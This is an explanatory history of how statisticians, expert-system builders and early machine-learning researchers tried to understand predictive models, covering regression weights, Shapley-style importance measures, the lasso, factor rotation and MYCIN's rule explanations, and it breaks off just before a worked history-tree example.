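# How researchers tried to understand statistical and learned models before "interpretability" was a field

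## What were people asking before they asked about interpretability?

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something nobody knows yet. A doctor might enter a patient's age, blood pressure and pulse and get back a 12 per cent chance of death within the month. The facts are the model's input variables, which machine-learning researchers usually call features, and the guess is its prediction. In classical statistics, a person chooses the form of the equation and a computer estimates a few numbers in it from past cases. Machine-learning methods use the data to determine more of the model's form.

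Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand what a model does or why it gave a particular output. This definition is loose, and Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the lack of an accepted rigorous one among the field's open problems. Well before the term became standard, statisticians, builders of expert systems and early machine-learning researchers were trying to understand their models, but each group asked different questions.

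### Four kinds of model

Most of this history concerns four kinds of model. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, a guide to a tree-growing program named rpart, includes a data set small enough to use with all four. Paramedics treated 168 people in cardiac arrest and revived 24 of them on the spot. The researchers had fourteen input variables for each person, including age, sex, the time from the attack to first care, the heart's initial rhythm, and the response to defibrillation and to drugs. They wanted to identify the hard cases early, because hospitals later resuscitated some of the people the paramedics could not.

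Linear regression is the oldest of the four. Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were using it at the beginning of the nineteenth century. The prediction is a weighted sum:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input. Each b is a number, called a weight or coefficient, and the usual fitting procedure picks the weights that make the total squared error on past cases as small as possible. Take a single input x, equal to 1 if the initial rhythm was ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythms that an electric shock can sometimes correct) and 0 if it was anything else. The paramedics revived 22 of the 35 people with x = 1 and 2 of the 133 with x = 0, so the fitted equation is

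chance of revival = 0.015 + 0.614x

The second number can be read directly as a difference in probability. People with one of these rhythms had a chance of revival about 61 percentage points higher than people without one. In a model with several inputs, a weight is the change in the prediction when its input goes up by one unit and the others stay the same.

For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians usually prefer logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to keep the prediction between 0 and 1. Medical researchers used it widely. *Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models*, a 2005 study of deaths from head injury, counted 45,646 PubMed publications for logistic regression and 8,015 for neural networks, and suggested that people liked logistic regression because it is easy to use and its parameters are interpretable.

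By contrast, an if-then rule that fits the same patients is "if the initial rhythm was neither fibrillation nor tachycardia, and drugs brought no improvement, then predict that the paramedics will not revive the patient." Of the 168 patients, 100 met both conditions, and the paramedics revived none of them. A rule covers only the cases that meet its conditions, so a working model needs a set of rules. A specialist can write them by hand, or a program can derive them from data.

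A decision tree arranges such conditions so that every case follows exactly one path. The rpart tree for these patients splits first on rhythm and then on response to treatment, which gives four groups:

| Initial rhythm | Response to treatment | Revived | Not revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation or tachycardia | Improved after defibrillation | 20 | 5 |
| Fibrillation or tachycardia | No change or worse after defibrillation | 2 | 8 |
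| Any other | Improved after drugs | 2 | 31 |
| Any other | No change or worse after drugs | 0 | 100 |

The standard way of growing a tree comes from *Classification and Regression Trees* (CART), a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* explains the method step by step. The program scores the "impurity" of a group, often by the Gini measure, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions. A group with only one outcome scores 0, and an even split between two outcomes scores 0.5. The program tries every possible split on every input and keeps the one that lowers the average impurity most. Among the 168 patients, the starting impurity is 0.245. Splitting on rhythm gives one group at 0.467 and a much larger one at 0.030, for a weighted average of 0.121, about half the starting value. The program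 then repeats the search inside each branch. If nothing stopped it, it would continue until every group was pure, and the tree would mostly reflect chance patterns in its own data. CART therefore cuts the tree back by adding a fixed penalty for each final group, and it chooses the size of the penalty using cases held out of the fitting.

A neural network also computes weighted sums, but in layers. The inputs feed a layer of intermediate units, each of which adds up its inputs with its own weights and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The results feed another layer or the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) call the intermediate units "hidden" because the task does not specify what values they should take. Their training procedure starts with small random weights, then repeatedly calculates how the error would change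 with each weight and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with no hidden units and one S-curve output is logistic regression, as *Using Neural Networks with Routine Health Records to Identify Suicide Risk* points out. Adding a hidden layer makes the model harder to understand. With five hidden units, a network for the cardiac-arrest data has 81 numbers to fit. Age enters five different sums, each sum passes through a curve, and the output unit combines the results. No single number in the network is the effect of age, and how ten extra years change the prediction depends on everything else about the patient.

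### What makes a model a black box

Engineers used "black box" for a sealed device with input and output terminals, whose contents they had to infer by trying inputs and observing the outputs. Applied to models, the phrase means that a person can observe the outputs but cannot follow the workings. It fits neural networks rather poorly, because they are not sealed. Héder (2023), in *Explainable AI*, notes that anyone can examine every detail of a machine-generated model, but that people lack understanding of it. He prefers the term "epistemic opacity" and treats transparency as relative to the observer's knowledge. The phrase can also mean something different in older statistical writing. When Breiman (2001) refers to the inside of the black box, the box contains nature, meaning the unknown process that turns inputs into responses, and the statistician's model is a guess at its contents.

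People could sometimes work out what a network's hidden units were doing. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six on-off inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, they looked at the weights and could see how it worked. For each hidden unit, inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero, both hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel. This explained the trained network completely, but the network had only seventeen adjustable numbers and a task whose right answer everyone knew, so it was easier to follow than a decision tree with several thousand branches would be.

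### Three different questions

Statisticians mostly asked which inputs matter. Breiman gives two goals for analysing data, prediction and "information", by which he means learning how nature associates the response with the inputs. For the cardiac-arrest data, an answer would be that the initial rhythm matters a great deal for patients in general, with a figure for how much and preferably a margin of error. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), an openly partisan paper, treats all of explainable AI as this one problem of quantifying and communicating what each input contributes. This fairly describes the statisticians' side of the history but leaves out the other two communities.

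Builders of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge in the form of rules, had users who wanted to know why the system gave a particular answer. A paramedic advised to stop treating a patient on site and drive to the hospital can use a reason specific to that patient, such as that the heart rhythm was of the wrong kind and drugs did not help. The average importance of heart rhythm across 168 people is of little use to the paramedic. Rules are well suited to explaining individual cases, and the medical program MYCIN, which *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) takes as the standard early case, used its rules to explain its recommendations after the fact.

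Early machine learning researchers asked whether a person could read the rules or tree that a program had learned. They called this comprehensibility. For the four groups in the table above, it would mean that a physician could understand them, check them against experience, and apply them without a computer. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, classification trees "were invented twice", by statisticians with CART and by Quinlan and others in machine learning.

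Later writers separate some of these questions by distinguishing local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, as the expert-system builders wanted to do. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, but writers differ on what that means. Molnar and colleagues use "global" for methods that describe how a model behaves on average over a data set, which is close to the statisticians' question. Héder uses it for making the entire model understandable, for instance through a simpler stand-in that reproduces its behaviour, which is closer to comprehensibility.

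### How a model can pass on one question and fail on another

A decision tree is easy to read but can mislead readers about which inputs matter. The American Mathematical Society's article describes a study of 215 heart-attack patients in San Diego, with 19 input variables. The tree built by the CART program used only three: the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and the presence of sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. The article's conclusion that these three factors play an important role in survival seems reasonable, but the tree does not show that the other sixteen are unimportant. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, CART keeps whichever gives a slightly better split. The other may never appear in the tree, even though a tree built without the first would have used it and predicted almost as well. Statisticians call this masking. *Brief history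 of classification and regression trees* (Loh, 2015) lists a score for detecting it among CART's additions to earlier tree methods.

The paramedics' data could easily contain a case of this. Fibrillation tends to give way to a flat line as the minutes pass, so a delay in reaching the patient might matter a great deal. But a tree that already splits on heart rhythm might not include the delay, and the table would still be perfectly readable without it.

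A regression equation with 300 inputs has a weight for each one, which gives some indication of which inputs matter, but nobody can hold the whole equation in mind. Molnar and colleagues make the same point about linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions, and about deep trees. An expert system with hundreds of rules may give a few lines of justification for each piece of advice, while its overall behaviour is hard to understand even for the people who wrote it. An analyst can rank a neural network's inputs without reading any of its weights, by changing one input at a time and recording how far the prediction moves.

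None of the three questions is about causes, and this has practical consequences. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recounts a well-known project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate model. The researchers had also trained a rule-based model, and when they read its rules they found that it classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a later model of 14,199 pneumonia patients that contained the same pattern. A hospital that used that model without inspecting it would have given asthmatics lower priority for admission. The researchers in the original project worried that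 the neural network might contain other such patterns that nobody could find or correct, so they chose a logistic regression instead. Reading the rules had revealed the asthma pattern, but recognising it as a problem required medical knowledge from outside the model.

### Turing's remark

The idea that people might build a machine they don't understand is older than most of these methods. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that researchers write a simple "child" program and teach it, instead of programming an adult mind. He wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behavior. He expected this to be most true late in the machine's education.

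Turing made the remark while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. If the teacher of a learning machine has no such picture, Lovelace's objection looks strange. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) presents the remark as pointing out the challenge of interpretability, but Turing used the teacher's ignorance to support his argument and proposed no remedy for it.

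A few pages earlier, Turing described a different kind of opacity. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Turing understood that program because he had written it, but the person who builds and trains a learning machine may understand it no better than an outsider does.

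Attempts to understand statistical and learned models under older names run from nineteenth-century regression to the mid-2010s. In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and networks with many hidden layers came into wide use. Molnar and colleagues estimate that interpretable machine learning took off as a field in about 2015, based on Google searches and on papers that used its name or "Explainable AI". These counts measure the spread of a label, so they are little help in judging how much work came before it. They do give a rough date after which most people working on the problem had a name for it.

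## How did statisticians judge which input variables mattered?

Linear regression gives each input a coefficient. The first problem with comparing coefficients to find out which inputs matter most is that their sizes depend on the units of measurement. If a researcher records height in metres instead of centimetres, the coefficient for height becomes a hundred times larger, although nothing about the people has changed.

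The usual remedy is a standardised coefficient, which psychologists call a beta weight:

standardised coefficient = b × (standard deviation of the input) / (standard deviation of the outcome)

An input's standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction changes when that input rises by one standard deviation and the other inputs stay the same. It puts all inputs on one scale, but it depends on who is in the sample. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 points and rises by half a point with each year of age. If ages in the sample have a standard deviation of 15 years, the standardised coefficient for age is about 0.38. A study that recruits only people in their early sixties, whose ages have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, would get about 0.04, even though a year of age has the same effect on blood pressure.

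The political scientist Christopher Achen, whose 1982 book on regression has a chapter on the importance of a variable, preferred raw coefficients when the variables have natural units. Grömping reviews the dispute in *Variable importance in regression models* (2015) and agrees that standardising introduces an artificial element.

### What correlated inputs do to the coefficients

If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, each one's importance can be measured by its squared standardised coefficient. This equals the input's squared correlation with the outcome, and the squares add up to R², the share of the outcome's variance that the equation accounts for. Outside designed experiments, however, inputs are nearly always correlated.

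Take two inputs that correlate 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome and 0.7 with each other. The standardised coefficients are

b₁ = (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.49

b₂ = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.16

and R² is 0.6b₁ + 0.5b₂ ≈ 0.373. Going by the coefficients, the second input is about a third as important as the first. But an equation with only the second input would account for 25 per cent of the variance, against 36 per cent for the first. The coefficient is small because most of what the second input has to offer is already in the first.

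Small changes in the data can also change the coefficients a lot. If the second input's correlation with the outcome were 0.45 instead of 0.5, its coefficient would fall from 0.16 to 0.06, and at 0.42 it would be zero. With 100 cases, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 0.22, so the second input's true coefficient could be positive or negative.

Statisticians repeatedly warned against using regression weights to judge which inputs mattered. The main conclusion of *The Beta or Not the Beta, What Is the Research Question* (Brown, 1992) is that beta weights cannot show how important inputs are, or even rank them by importance. Dawes gave a more practical reason to distrust these weights in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). He used test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' previous college to predict how a university faculty would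 later rate its graduate students. When he weighted the three standardised inputs equally, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Regression weights estimated on half of the sample and tested on the rest did worse, and the admissions committee did much worse, at 0.19. If equal weights can predict new cases better than fitted weights, the differences among the fitted weights are poor evidence about which inputs matter.

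### Hoffman's clinical judges

Psychologists asked which input variables mattered partly to understand human experts. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) studied how clinicians combine information about a patient. He could not observe their reasoning, so he gave them cases described entirely by numbers, recorded their judgments, and fitted a regression that predicted each person's judgments from the numbers.

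Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. For one judge, a weighted sum of the nine, fitted by regression, correlated 0.948 with the ratings, about as high as possible given the judge's consistency on a second round of rating. For the other, the correlation was 0.829, which left nearly 18 per cent of the consistent variation unexplained. Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the inputs according to how much they had relied on each. The points matched the regression well for only one judge.

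A psychologist rated sociability from eight personality scores and gave a long account of looking for patterns in them. According to this account, some scores counted only in pairs and mainly at the extremes. Hoffman built a model with those features. It correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. The psychologist had also overestimated how much the pairs contributed. Hoffman admitted that this was a sample of one, but it is an early case of checking an expert's explanation of his own judgments against a model of them.

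He did not claim that a model with a good fit showed how the judge thought. For positive scores X and Y, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) give identical answers, so no set of judgments could show which one a judge was using. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to express this. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, so a chemist cannot tell them apart by composition alone.

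Hoffman needed weights that he could compare between judges, and beta weights would not do. He proposed multiplying each input's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the judgment and dividing by R²:

relative weight of input i = bᵢ × rᵢ / R²

These weights always add up to 1. In the example with two inputs they are 0.79 and 0.21.

Hoffman illustrated the advantage with two inputs that correlate 0.707 with each other. The first correlates 0.4 with the judgment and the second has no correlation with it. Their beta weights are 0.8 and −0.566. Statisticians call the second input a suppressor, because it helps by cancelling irrelevant variation in the first. Hoffman pointed out that it would get the same beta weight if the judge had never seen it. His relative weights are 1 and 0, which seems right for a study of what the judge used. For someone who only wants to predict the judgment,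 however, the suppressor is useful, because including it doubles R² from 0.16 to 0.32.

The measure could also give an input a negative share of the explained variance, a flaw that most later writers considered fatal. In the example with two inputs, if the second input's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes, its coefficient becomes negative while its correlation stays positive. The relative weights are then 1.18 and −0.18, and a share of minus 18 per cent is hard to interpret. Joe Ward, another psychologist, rejected the measure, and so did Richard Darlington in a 1968 review, *Multiple Regression in Psychological Research and Practice*. In 1987 the statistician John Pratt derived the same measure from a set of axioms that no other measure satisfies, which won it some new supporters. According to Grömping, even these supporters now treat a negative share as a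 sign that something is wrong and look for its cause before drawing any conclusion.

Darlington compared the available measures and found different uses for them. He called an input's plain correlation with the outcome its validity. This measure has the advantage of not depending on the other inputs in the equation. He called the increase in R² when the input is added after all the others its usefulness. This is a good guide for deciding whether to collect that input for prediction. Ranking inputs by their t-statistics, as researchers often do, gives the same order as ranking them by usefulness. Darlington thought that an input's independent contribution to variance has no meaning when the inputs are correlated.

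### Averaging over orders

It is difficult to judge inputs by how much each adds to R², because the gain depends on the order in which they enter the equation. In the example, the first input adds 0.36 if it enters before the second, but only 0.373 − 0.25 = 0.123 if it enters after. The second input adds 0.25 if it enters before the first and 0.013 if it enters after. In either order, the two gains sum to the full R² of 0.373.

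In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed taking the average over all possible orders. For two inputs that gives

first input: (0.36 + 0.123) / 2 ≈ 0.241

second input: (0.25 + 0.013) / 2 ≈ 0.131

These two shares add up to R², and neither can be negative, because adding an input to a linear regression never lowers R².

Few people noticed the idea at the time. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, attribute this to the computing it required. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible subsets, each of which needs its own regression, and twenty have more than a million. The textbook was also hard to find, and still was in 2016, according to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

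The proposal became better known through William Kruskal, a statistician who had surveyed the meanings of relative importance in *Concepts of relative importance* (1984). In a 1987 article, Kruskal argued that an analyst can enter the inputs in their natural order if they have a relevant one, and he recommended averaging over the possible orders if they don't. His version differed slightly from the original proposal in that he measured each gain as a proportion of the variance still unexplained when the input entered. In the example this gives 0.262 and 0.135, which do not add up to R².

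Researchers then kept reinventing the method. Chevan and Sutherland (1991) called it hierarchical partitioning and extended it to logistic regression and other models. Budescu (1993) reached the same averages in a different way, which he called dominance analysis. One input completely dominates another if it would add more to R² no matter which other inputs were already in the equation. With ten inputs, testing this for a single pair requires 256 comparisons, one for each subset of the other eight. If even one comparison goes the other way, neither input completely dominates, although one may still have the higher average. The comparisons can show when a ranking depends on which other inputs are present, which an average hides, though Grömping finds this level of detail confusing and would rather see the effort go into a better model.

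### The connection with game theory

In 1992 John Stufken pointed out that the averages were already familiar in another field. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had asked in 1953 how the members of a group should divide what they earn together, when each person's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His answer, the Shapley value, gives player i the amount

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

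where p is the number of players, v(S) is what a coalition S can earn on its own, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. The second is what player i adds on joining them.

To apply this to regression, let the inputs be the players and let v(S) be the R² of an equation that uses only the inputs in S. With two inputs, the only coalitions that leave out the first input are the empty one and the one containing the second input. Both have a weight of ½, so

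φ₁ = ½ (0.36 − 0) + ½ (0.373 − 0.25) ≈ 0.241

which is exactly the average over orders.

Shapley had proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total; players who contribute identically must receive equal shares; a player who never adds anything must receive nothing; and a player's shares from two separate games must add up to that player's share of the combined game. These are conditions for dividing earnings fairly among people, and it is hard to say why the relation between rainfall and crop yield, for example, should meet them. Grömping noted in 2015 that nobody had yet worked out what the conditions imply statistically, so it was unclear whether the proof gave importance measures the justification they had lacked.

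The table compares the measures on the same example. The sums come from unrounded figures.

| Measure | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the outcome | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.610 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 0.240 | 0.025 | 0.265 |
| Gain in R² when entered last (usefulness) | 0.123 | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Hoffman's product, b × r | 0.294 | 0.078 | 0.373 |
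| Average over orders (Shapley value) | 0.241 | 0.131 | 0.373 |
| Feldman's weighted average | 0.338 | 0.035 | 0.373 |

All of them rank the first input above the second, but the first input's figure ranges from less than one and a half times the second's to almost ten times.

The last row shows a method that Barry Feldman proposed in 2005. Feldman considered inputs with a coefficient of zero spurious and thought that their share should be zero. Plain averaging does not guarantee this. If the second input in the example had a correlation of 0.42 with the outcome, its coefficient would be zero, but its average over orders would still be 0.088. Feldman therefore gave more weight to the orders in which the early inputs account for a lot of variance, which brings the share of such inputs down to zero. He patented the method in the United States, so Grömping's software package offers it only to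 users elsewhere.

Grömping argued in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) that whether an input with a zero coefficient should get a zero share of the explained variance depends on what causes what. Suppose the outcome is a worker's output and the first input is skill. If the second input is training, which affects output only by increasing skill, its coefficient is zero when skill is in the equation, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that training doesn't matter. If the second input is instead a certificate that skilled workers receive and that does nothing for output, zero is the right answer. Both cases can produce exactly the same correlations. Averaging over the orders in which inputs can be added to the equation gives the second input a moderate share in either case, which Grömping regards as a sensible precaution when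 the causes are unknown. However, the manager can't decide from that share alone whether to pay for training.

Researchers have tried to settle the matter by simulation. Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) generated data under various conditions and recorded how often each of eight methods identified the dominant input. Budescu's method and a faster approximation by Jeff Johnson did best. But such a test has to define the dominant input beforehand, and people had been arguing about that definition. On real data, the methods often rank the inputs in the same order but assign them different shares of importance. Grömping tried them on data from 182 Swiss provinces, predicting a fertility index from five social measures. Leaving aside the gains measured by adding inputs in a single fixed order, every method ranked education first and most ranked army examination results second, but the share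 they gave to examination results varied widely.

Statisticians also extended the approach to models other than linear regression, which have no single accepted equivalent of R². Acemoglu and colleagues warn that one common substitute, the log-likelihood, is not zero for a model without inputs, so the shares do not add up to the total. From 2010, machine-learning researchers applied the Shapley formula to single predictions. Breiman's random forests included a different measure, based on shuffling an input's values. After statisticians had worked on regression metrics for half a century, Grömping concluded that all the available ones still had "a heuristic touch", but that some were useful for a rough assessment when there was no good theory of the subject.

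### Choosing a few inputs

Many researchers wanted a shorter equation with only the important inputs, rather than an importance score for every input. In 1960 M. A. Efroymson described a computer procedure for finding one, which became known as stepwise regression. The program starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most, if the improvement passes a statistical test. After each addition, it removes any earlier input that has become unnecessary. It stops when no input qualifies to be added or removed.

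A common form of the test divides the gain in R² by (1 − R²) / (n − k − 1), where n is the number of cases and k is the number of inputs, including the new one. The new input enters if the result is about 4 or more. In the example with two inputs and 100 cases, the first input enters easily. The second would add 0.013 to R², which gives a result of about 1.9, so the procedure leaves it out. With 300 cases and the same correlations, the result is about 5.9, and the second input enters. Whether an input appears in the final equation therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the input.

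The tests also become misleading when the program searches through many candidates. If twenty independent inputs are pure noise, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5 per cent level is about 64 per cent. Grömping also pointed out in 2007 that researchers who judge importance by the order of selection rely on a single order and ignore all the others, so the result can be quite arbitrary.

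Robert Tibshirani proposed a different approach in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). He gave two reasons why analysts are often unhappy with ordinary regression. The first was accuracy, since fitted coefficients can vary so much from sample to sample that shrinking them towards zero improves predictions. The second was interpretation, since analysts with many inputs would often like a smaller set that shows the strongest effects. Stepwise and similar methods give a short equation, but a small change in the data can produce a very different one because each input is either kept or dropped. Ridge regression, an older method that shrinks the coefficients, is more stable but keeps every input.

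The lasso picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error, subject to a limit t on the sum of their absolute sizes:

minimise Σ (y − b₀ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − …)² subject to |b₁| + |b₂| + … ≤ t

The outer sum runs over the cases. An equivalent version replaces the limit with a penalty, minimising half the average squared error plus λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …). A larger λ corresponds to a tighter limit.

The penalty version makes it easier to see why some coefficients become exactly zero. Moving a coefficient from zero to a small amount δ adds λδ to the penalty. It reduces the error term by roughly δ times the covariance between that input and the part of the outcome that the other inputs don't explain. If this covariance is smaller than λ, the penalty rises by more than the error term falls, so the best value is zero. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, so the same move adds a penalty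 proportional to δ², which is tiny compared with the reduction in error. It therefore makes coefficients small but almost never zero.

In the standardised example, λ = 0.2 gives coefficients of 0.37 and 0.04. At λ = 0.3, the first is 0.30 and the second is zero, because the covariance between the second input and the remaining error is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.29, which is less than λ. Analysts usually choose λ by trying several values and seeing which predicts held-out cases best.

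In his main example with real data, Tibshirani used eight clinical measurements to predict the level of a protein in the blood of 97 men with prostate cancer. The lasso kept the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, and it set the coefficients of the other five measurements to zero. Molnar and colleagues classify the lasso as a way to reduce the number of parts a person has to interpret. As with the inputs missing from the San Diego heart-attack tree, a zero coefficient does not show that a measurement is unimportant.

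### When the selected set changes with the sample

By the early 2000s, some data sets had far more inputs than cases. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (2003), Guyon and Elisseeff described studies that tried to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people using the activity of 6,000 to 60,000 genes, often with fewer than 100 patients. They listed three aims for selecting variables: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data.

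Guyon and Elisseeff distinguished relevant inputs from useful ones. A set of genes that predicts well can omit many relevant genes, because a gene may add little once a similar one is included. Masking keeps inputs out of a decision tree for the same reason. Scoring each input separately can instead fill the set with near-duplicates, and it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In their example of such a combination, the outcome is "yes" exactly when two inputs differ, so each input is useless alone but the two together determine the outcome.

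When several inputs carry similar information, chance decides which of them the method selects. In the running example, the first input is more correlated with the outcome in the population. But if the data are roughly normal, the second will have the higher correlation in about one in eight samples of 50 cases, and forward selection and the lasso would then both select it first. With thousands of correlated genes, such reversals happen all the time. An earlier team had published a set of 70 genes for predicting whether a patient's breast cancer would spread. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2005) applied the same method to the same data and found several other sets of 70 genes that predicted about equally well. The ranking of the genes also changed considerably with the choice of patients. The original list therefore did not show that those 70 genes drive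 the disease. Researchers who used selection to find informative locations in brain scans had the same problem.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a remedy in *Stability Selection* (2010). The analyst draws many random subsamples, each half the size of the full data set, and runs the lasso or another selection method on every one. The analyst then counts how often each input appears and keeps only those that appear in more than a chosen proportion of runs, for example 90 per cent. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

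q² / [(2π − 1) p]

where p is the number of inputs, q is the average number selected in a run, and π is the required proportion. With 1,000 inputs, 20 selections per run and a 90 per cent requirement, the limit is 0.5. The main assumptions are that the method picks all irrelevant inputs equally often and does no worse than guessing, and correlated data can easily violate the first.

Stability selection is good at excluding inputs selected by chance, but it can also exclude inputs that matter. If every run selects just one of two nearly identical inputs, and each is selected about half the time, both fail a 90 per cent requirement. Zou and Hastie introduced the elastic net in 2005. It adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, which encourages strongly correlated inputs to enter together with similar coefficients. The resulting list is longer, but it shows more fairly which inputs carry the information.

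### Rotation in factor analysis

Factor analysts had long faced the problem of choosing among descriptions that fit equally well. Factor analysis tries to account for the correlations among many measured variables using a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists used it to look for the abilities behind scores on mental tests. The method produces a table of loadings, which state how strongly each test depends on each factor. Here are two such tables for four invented tests:

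| Test | Factor A | Factor B | Factor A, rotated | Factor B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Geometry | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For vocabulary and reading, this is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 with the unrotated loadings and 0.85² ≈ 0.72 with the rotated ones. For vocabulary and arithmetic, it is zero with both. The second pair of columns is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would reproduce the correlations just as well. But a psychologist would read the unrotated loadings as a general ability plus a leaning towards words or numbers, and the rotated ones as separate verbal and mathematical abilities.

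Data cannot decide between the two, so factor analysts needed another basis for choosing. In the 1930s and 1940s L. L. Thurstone argued for what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on only some of the factors and many loadings are close to zero. At first analysts looked for it by turning the axes on a graph by hand, and two of them could get different results. Henry Kaiser replaced this with a formula in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis* (1958). In its basic form, varimax finds the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. In the unrotated columns every squared loading is 0.36, so both variances are zero. In the rotated columns the squared loadings are either 0.72 or zero, and the variances add up to about 0.26, the highest sum any rotation can reach here.

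Varimax turned a preference for readable results into a number that a computer could maximise, nearly four decades before the lasso. Kaiser ultimately judged a rotation by whether the same factors appeared when a researcher changed the set of tests, rather than by its simplicity. He argued that varimax tended to produce this stability.

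## How did expert systems explain their advice, and where did they fall short?

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, gave reasons for its advice on individual patients, which the statisticians' measures of importance could not do. It advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the blood or with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The program asked for facts about the patient, worked out which organisms were probably responsible, and recommended drugs.

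### Rules, certainty factors and backward chaining

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, or production rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is Gram-negative (one of two groups that a laboratory dye distinguishes) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

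The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (the statement is known to be false) to +1 (known to be true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981, *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*). MYCIN multiplies this factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If the physician is only 0.5 certain that the organism is round, Rule 009 supports *Neisseria* with a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

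When two pieces of evidence with positive strengths a and b support the same conclusion, the combined certainty is

a + b(1 − a)

In one case that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the physician entered *E. coli* as a possibility with a certainty of 0.3. Three rules then raised the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The formula implies that the first rule had a strength of about 0.24, since 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47.

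MYCIN chose its rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and collected every rule that could reach a conclusion about it. To test a rule, it checked the rule's conditions, and each unknown condition became a new goal with rules of its own. If no rule could settle a goal, MYCIN prompted the physician for the information.

The rules were easy to translate into English because they were all built from a library of about 60 components. Each component had a template with blanks, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it. The templates also let the program search the rules. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, it looked through the rules about identity for those whose conclusion had *Neisseria* in the blank.

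### Moving up and down the history tree

As MYCIN worked, it stored each goal, the rules it had tried, and the reason for any failure. Scott and colleagues call this record the history tree. Here is a small one for an invented patient, using rules from their chapter.

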